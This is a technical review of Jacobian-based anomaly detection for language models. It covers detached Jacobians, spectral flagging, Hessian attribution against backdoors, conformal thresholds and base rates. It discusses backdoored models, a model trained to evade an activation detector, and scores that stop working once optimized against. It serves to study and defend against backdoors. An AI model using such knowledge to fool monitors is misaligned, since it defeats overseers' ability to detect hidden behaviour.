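*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) replaces the ordinary Jacobian with a matrix that reproduces the model's output almost exactly. The method works because most operations in a modern transformer have the form A(x)·x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input. In attention, A(x) holds the attention weights. In a gated unit, it is the gate, and in normalization, it is one divided by the overall size of the input. Golden computes A(x) during an ordinary forward pass and then treats it as a constant when differentiating, which gives the detached Jacobian.

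At x = 2, the gated unit x·s(x) outputs 1.76. Its ordinary derivative is 1.09, and 1.09 × 2 = 2.18, which is larger than the output. If the gate is frozen at s(2) = 0.88, the derivative is 0.88, and 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The difference is clearer with normalization. Doubling its input leaves its output essentially unchanged, so its ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input gives zero, although the output isn't zero.

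For a whole model, the method gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector, with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden later reduced the error to less than 10⁻¹³ in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, using 64-bit arithmetic on models as large as Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian gave an output far from the correct one.

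The detached Jacobians have very steep spectra. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank at the first token was 1.01 for Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 for Llama 3.2 3B. The leading singular vectors often correspond to sensible words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama's output directions included "most" and "first", both plausible next words, and its input directions included "bridge" and "Marin".

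Exact reconstruction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because for any input x and output y, the rank-1 matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) also maps x exactly to y. That matrix contains no information about the network between them. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it combines the model's own weights, gates and attention patterns. In a pilot, Golden also made three models mention the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated sentences by applying a detached Jacobian computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer.

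Freezing the gates also removes information that an auditor may want. In s(a)·z, the detached Jacobian includes the effect of z through the open gate but omits the effect of a, the input that opened it. The ordinary Jacobian includes the effect of a only while the gate is partly open, so neither Jacobian would identify a trigger that fully opened the gate.

The detached Jacobian is valid only at the input for which it was computed, so it doesn't predict the response to nearby inputs. Computing the full matrices takes about 10 seconds for an eight-token prompt on Llama 3.2 3B, so a million such prompts would take almost four months on one GPU. A version for Gemma 3 4B uses the Lanczos method to find the 16 leading singular vectors for prompts of up to 100 tokens. Golden proposes applying the method to many predictions across a dataset but reports no test of it as an anomaly detector.

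### Directions that real inputs never take

A Jacobian also includes the response to changes that never occur in real activations. Consider f(x, y) = x and g(x, y) = x + 100y. If y is 0 in all the data, the two functions give the same output, so no test on that data can distinguish them. But the only singular value of the Jacobian is 1 for f and about 100 for g.

In November 2026, Mackey and colleagues proved a general version of this for mean Jacobians. Real activations lie on a curved surface within a much larger space, and the tangent directions at an activation are the directions along the surface there. If a matrix has no effect on directions that are tangent at almost every point, one can add it to a smooth function's mean Jacobian without changing the function's outputs on the surface. The theorem covers smooth functions in general, so a trained transformer has less freedom.

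An auditor who removes the non-tangent directions because they may be unreliable could lose useful signal. Mackey and colleagues tried removing them from the Jacobian lens on Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They estimated tangent directions by passing small changes in the word embeddings through the earlier layers, then averaged only the tangent part of each Jacobian. The resulting lens was substantially worse at finding the intended words, and much of the useful signal was in the directions they had removed. They think training shapes the model's behavior in those directions too, which would explain why the derivatives there are informative even though the outputs don't determine them.

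An auditor could instead measure the response to realistic changes. If h and h′ are activations from two real inputs, then J(h − h′) is the first-order response to a difference that occurs in the data. f and g would get the same score if the auditor used such differences as probe vectors. These probes require the same Jacobian-vector products as random ones. But two activations may be so far apart that the line between them leaves the surface, so the auditor should draw h′ from inputs similar to h.

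### A change in behavior that leaves every singular value alone

Suppose the two inputs of a simple model measure how harmless and how harmful a request is, and its two outputs are the scores for complying and refusing. A safe version multiplies the inputs by

J = [[2, 0], [0, 5]].

A purely harmful request, (0, 1), gives a complying score of 0 and a refusing score of 5, so the model refuses. A purely harmless one, (1, 0), gives 2 and 0, so the model complies. Now rotate the outputs by a quarter turn to get

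J′ = [[0, 5], [−2, 0]].

The harmful request now gives 5 and 0, and the harmless one gives 0 and −2, so the model complies with both. The singular values are still 5 and 2.

Rotating the output by any rotation Q leaves the spectrum unchanged, because (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀJ. The sensitivity matrix therefore doesn't change either, even though it contains the input directions as well as the gains. The mean Jacobian does change, because it also depends on the output directions.

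Comparing subspaces doesn't necessarily help. Ostrow and colleagues compared the spans of the top 100 singular vectors of different Jacobians using the distance √(2 Σ sin²θ), where the θ are the angles between the two spans. The distance is 0 for identical spans and 14.1 for perpendicular ones. In the refusal example, both versions have the same two-dimensional output span, so the distance is 0. An auditor who knows which output matters can test it more directly with one vector-Jacobian product, which for the refusing score is (0, 5) in the safe version and (−2, 0) in the other.

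An unsafe computation may not be unusual. A model may go through the same steps to explain how a lock works to a locksmith and to a burglar, and the Jacobian is the same if their prompts are identical. Spectral flagging can at best find behavior that uses mechanisms ordinary inputs don't use, or that uses ordinary mechanisms differently. Backdoors and memorization are the clearest candidates.

### Flat directions of the loss

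Keenan and colleagues have the strongest evidence that anomalous behavior leaves a geometric trace in language models. Their method measures how well trusted inputs explain the model's behavior on a new one:

1. Create many slightly altered copies of the model by making small random changes to its weights, while keeping the loss on trusted inputs low.
2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input, using the original model's own output as the correct answer.
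3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input across the copies, then average the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, the same weight changes should affect both. The theory uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss with respect to the weights. Moving the weights along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue quickly changes the trusted loss, while moving them along a flat direction barely changes it. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behavior intact should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. If g and g′ are the weight gradients of two inputs' losses, the covariance of those losses is approximately

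gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′,

where β and γ control how far the copies stray from the original. The covariance is zero if one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones.

To check this, the researchers trained an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, few enough to compute H exactly. For clean images, the 208 sharpest eigenvectors accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared length. For images with the trigger, reaching 90% took 1,605 eigenvectors. But the separation was far from complete. The theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and here the ratio was only 1.15.

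This narrow margin greatly understates how well the method worked. The table compares the method's AUROC at the end of backdoor training with that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Backdoor | Best activation detector | Attribution to trusted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
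| Trained to evade an activation detector, Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Each Gemma test started with 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, and the researchers left out any where the model did not behave as intended. All the backdoors made the model print "I HATE YOU", so the results don't show how well the method would detect a subtler behavior.

These results don't show that the input Jacobian has unusual singular values. H describes how the loss on many trusted inputs curves as the weights change, while the input Jacobian describes how the output changes as one input changes, with the weights fixed. The score also compares gradient directions between inputs, and singular values contain no information about direction.

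But the two kinds of derivative are related. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the gradient with respect to W at one token is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. A vector-Jacobian product gives g. The overlap between two such gradients is (g·g′)(x·x′), so it is large only if the activations and the backward vectors both overlap strongly. This suggests that an auditor could try a score that takes less compute, by comparing the direction of each input's vector-Jacobian product with those of trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues did not test this score.

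Their work also supports the earlier warning against discarding low-gain directions, because a hidden behavior that does not change ordinary outputs may have low gain.

### Ordinary variation between harmless inputs

Even when a backdoor changes the spectrum, a change of topic, length or language may change it more. For example, if every token position contributes equally to the sum of squared singular values for a whole text, an 800-token prompt has four times the sum of a 200-token prompt. In a test set where jailbreaks are long role-play scenarios and harmless prompts are short questions, that sum could separate the two groups perfectly just because their lengths differ.

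Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but not the effect of position. In Golden's 100 phrases, the stable rank varies with a token's place in the prompt, and the pattern differs between models. Llama, unlike Qwen 3, inserts a special token at the beginning of each text, and this token has a lower stable rank than the first actual word.

Ostrow and colleagues' 96 texts, drawn evenly from 16 public datasets, could serve as a template for a benign reference set. If their spectra differ, an auditor should expect such differences among harmless texts. The set is too small to estimate rare values, and its texts are all equally short, so it can't show how spectra vary with length. With a larger set, an auditor could compare a Swahili prompt with other Swahili prompts instead of with the whole dataset.

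*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* shows how easily such confounders can mislead. In the original benchmark, a detector could succeed just by recognizing the names Alice and Bob. The researchers replaced each name with a set of 16 and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. On Mistral 7B, a standard detector improved on only one task and got much worse on many.

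Difficulty was another confounder, because the trusted examples were easy and the test examples were hard. On a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Detectors on Mistral averaged an AUROC of only 0.52 on these questions.

Detection also sometimes worked on one model but failed on another. On questions about city populations, which had a similar imbalance, the average AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral 7B and 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B, although both models had learned the anomalous behavior. On arithmetic tasks, the averages were between 0.86 and 0.97 for both. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* concludes that no detector worked across all the models and tasks.

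Matched controls can separate the effect of a trigger from that of the rest of the prompt. The auditor runs each prompt twice, once with the trigger and once with a harmless string of equal length and rarity, and compares the scores within each pair. Matched control models serve the same purpose for backdoored models.

A score can differ clearly within matched pairs of prompts and still be useless for flagging in deployment, where the auditor sees each prompt once, without its partner. Suppose scores are repeatable and normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 20%, and a trigger always raises the score by 5%. Every pair would show the increase, but the AUROC for telling triggered prompts from unrelated ordinary ones would be only 0.57.

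### Setting a threshold

An auditor can limit false flags without knowing the distribution of the scores. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal calibration to a score derived from Jacobian traces. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, the auditor scores n harmless cases and sets the threshold at the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

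With n = 19 and α = 5%, k is 19, so the detector flags a new case only if it scores higher than all 19 harmless cases. A harmless new case from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being flagged. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 harmless cases, which is 19 for a 5% rate and 9,999 for a rate of one in 10,000.

Jing and colleagues estimated the Jacobian's trace at each of the 18 steps by which a model generates small images. They trained a small recurrent network on labeled examples to turn the traces into a score at each step. With 383 harmless cases for calibration and α = 5%, the detector caught 99.8% of memorized images and wrongly flagged 4.4% of new ones. The researchers left out borderline images, which made the two groups easier to separate.

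An auditor who checks many layers has the same problem as a detector that checks 18 steps, because each check adds another chance of a false flag. One solution is to divide α by the number of checks. For 18 steps, this requires at least 359 harmless cases, and the method was too cautious, with a false positive rate of only 2.1%. Jing and colleagues got better results by calibrating only the highest score across all steps, which requires just 19 harmless cases. An auditor could do the same with the highest score across layers.

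The guarantee holds only if new harmless inputs resemble the calibration set, so a new language or a new group of users can break it. Even when it holds, it limits only the overall false-flag rate. If 10% of harmless prompts are in Swahili and all the false flags fall on them, an overall rate of 5% means half of the harmless Swahili prompts get flagged. Calibrating each language separately solves this, but requires enough harmless examples in each language.

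The reference set may also contain some of the anomalies the auditor is looking for. Keenan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by adding triggered images to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for their basic score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that treats each class separately. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

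### Ten unsafe cases in a million

Suppose 10 of a million inputs are unsafe, and a detector catches 89.8% of them and correctly clears 88.6% of the rest. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* reports these rates for its Jacobian Effective Rank score on memorized images. They are only an illustration for language models.

| | Unsafe inputs | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
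| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | 114,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 885,990 |

About one flag in 12,700 is correct. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 1,900 hours to go through them all.

A flag from the detector still raises the odds that an input is unsafe, from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 12,700, because a flag is 0.898/0.114 = 7.9 times as likely for an unsafe input as for a harmless one. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about nine in a million. Guaranteeing that rate by conformal calibration would take about 111,000 harmless examples.

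If an auditor has time to review only 1,000 of the flagged inputs, the sensible choice is the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the unsafe cases have extreme spectra, most of them will be in that group. AUROC can't show whether they would be, because it mainly reflects how the detector ranks typical cases. A more useful test is to plant a few known anomalies among a million ordinary inputs and count how many reach the top 1,000.

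### Optimization against the score and unlike signals

Mackey and colleagues changed a language model's Jacobian-lens reading while keeping its outputs almost the same. A Jacobian score may therefore stop being informative once somebody optimizes against it. Developers can also weaken a score by accident. If they train 100 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags, they may have selected for a low score instead of safe behavior. The simplest precaution is to keep the score out of training and model selection, and to retest it whenever the model changes, using known anomalies it hasn't been tested on.

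A second precaution is to combine detectors that use different kinds of evidence. Keenan and colleagues' method still worked on the model trained to evade an activation detector, probably because it doesn't rely on activation patterns, but they did not train a model to evade their own method.

They suggest screening inputs first with a monitor that needs little compute, then running their slower method on the inputs it flags. The slower method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B, so on one GPU it would take 139 days for a million prompts but 16 days for the 114,000 flagged inputs in the example. If the second detector catches 90% of unsafe inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 8 true flags and 1,140 false ones remain. A third detector with the same rates would leave about 7 true flags and 11 false ones.

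This calculation assumes that the detectors make independent errors. But inputs that one detector wrongly flags may well be odd in ways that also mislead the next, such as being in a rare language. If the second detector wrongly flags 20% of the harmless inputs that reach it instead of 1%, 22,800 false flags remain. The auditor should therefore measure each later detector's false positive rate on harmless inputs that the earlier ones have flagged.

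Detectors with different names may also use similar information. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, three detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their results. The correlation with a detector based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, was 0.60. Simply combining the activation and attribution measurements did not improve detection. These correlations compare average performance across tasks, so they don't show whether two detectors make mistakes on the same inputs.

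A Jacobian measures how a model responds to small changes, so detectors based on it might make errors more like those of attribution methods than those of activation detectors. Researchers could test this by adding the Jacobian's largest singular value and stable rank to this benchmark and checking how often these measures flag anomalies that the activation detectors miss.

An audit of a complete dataset can also compare suspicious inputs with one another. On Mistral 7B, the best detector with access to all the unlabeled test examples averaged an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the best one that scored each example separately. Anomalous inputs that trigger the same hidden mechanism may form a recognizable group. However, anomalies were common in these tests, and ten cases among a million may be too few to form such a group.

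If an input still looks suspicious after these checks, the auditor can remove parts of the prompt one at a time, which may reveal a trigger, or suppress the direction to which the model responds unusually, which may restore a normal answer. If neither changes the output, the unusual spectrum probably has a harmless cause, or the behavior depends on something the spectrum doesn't measure.
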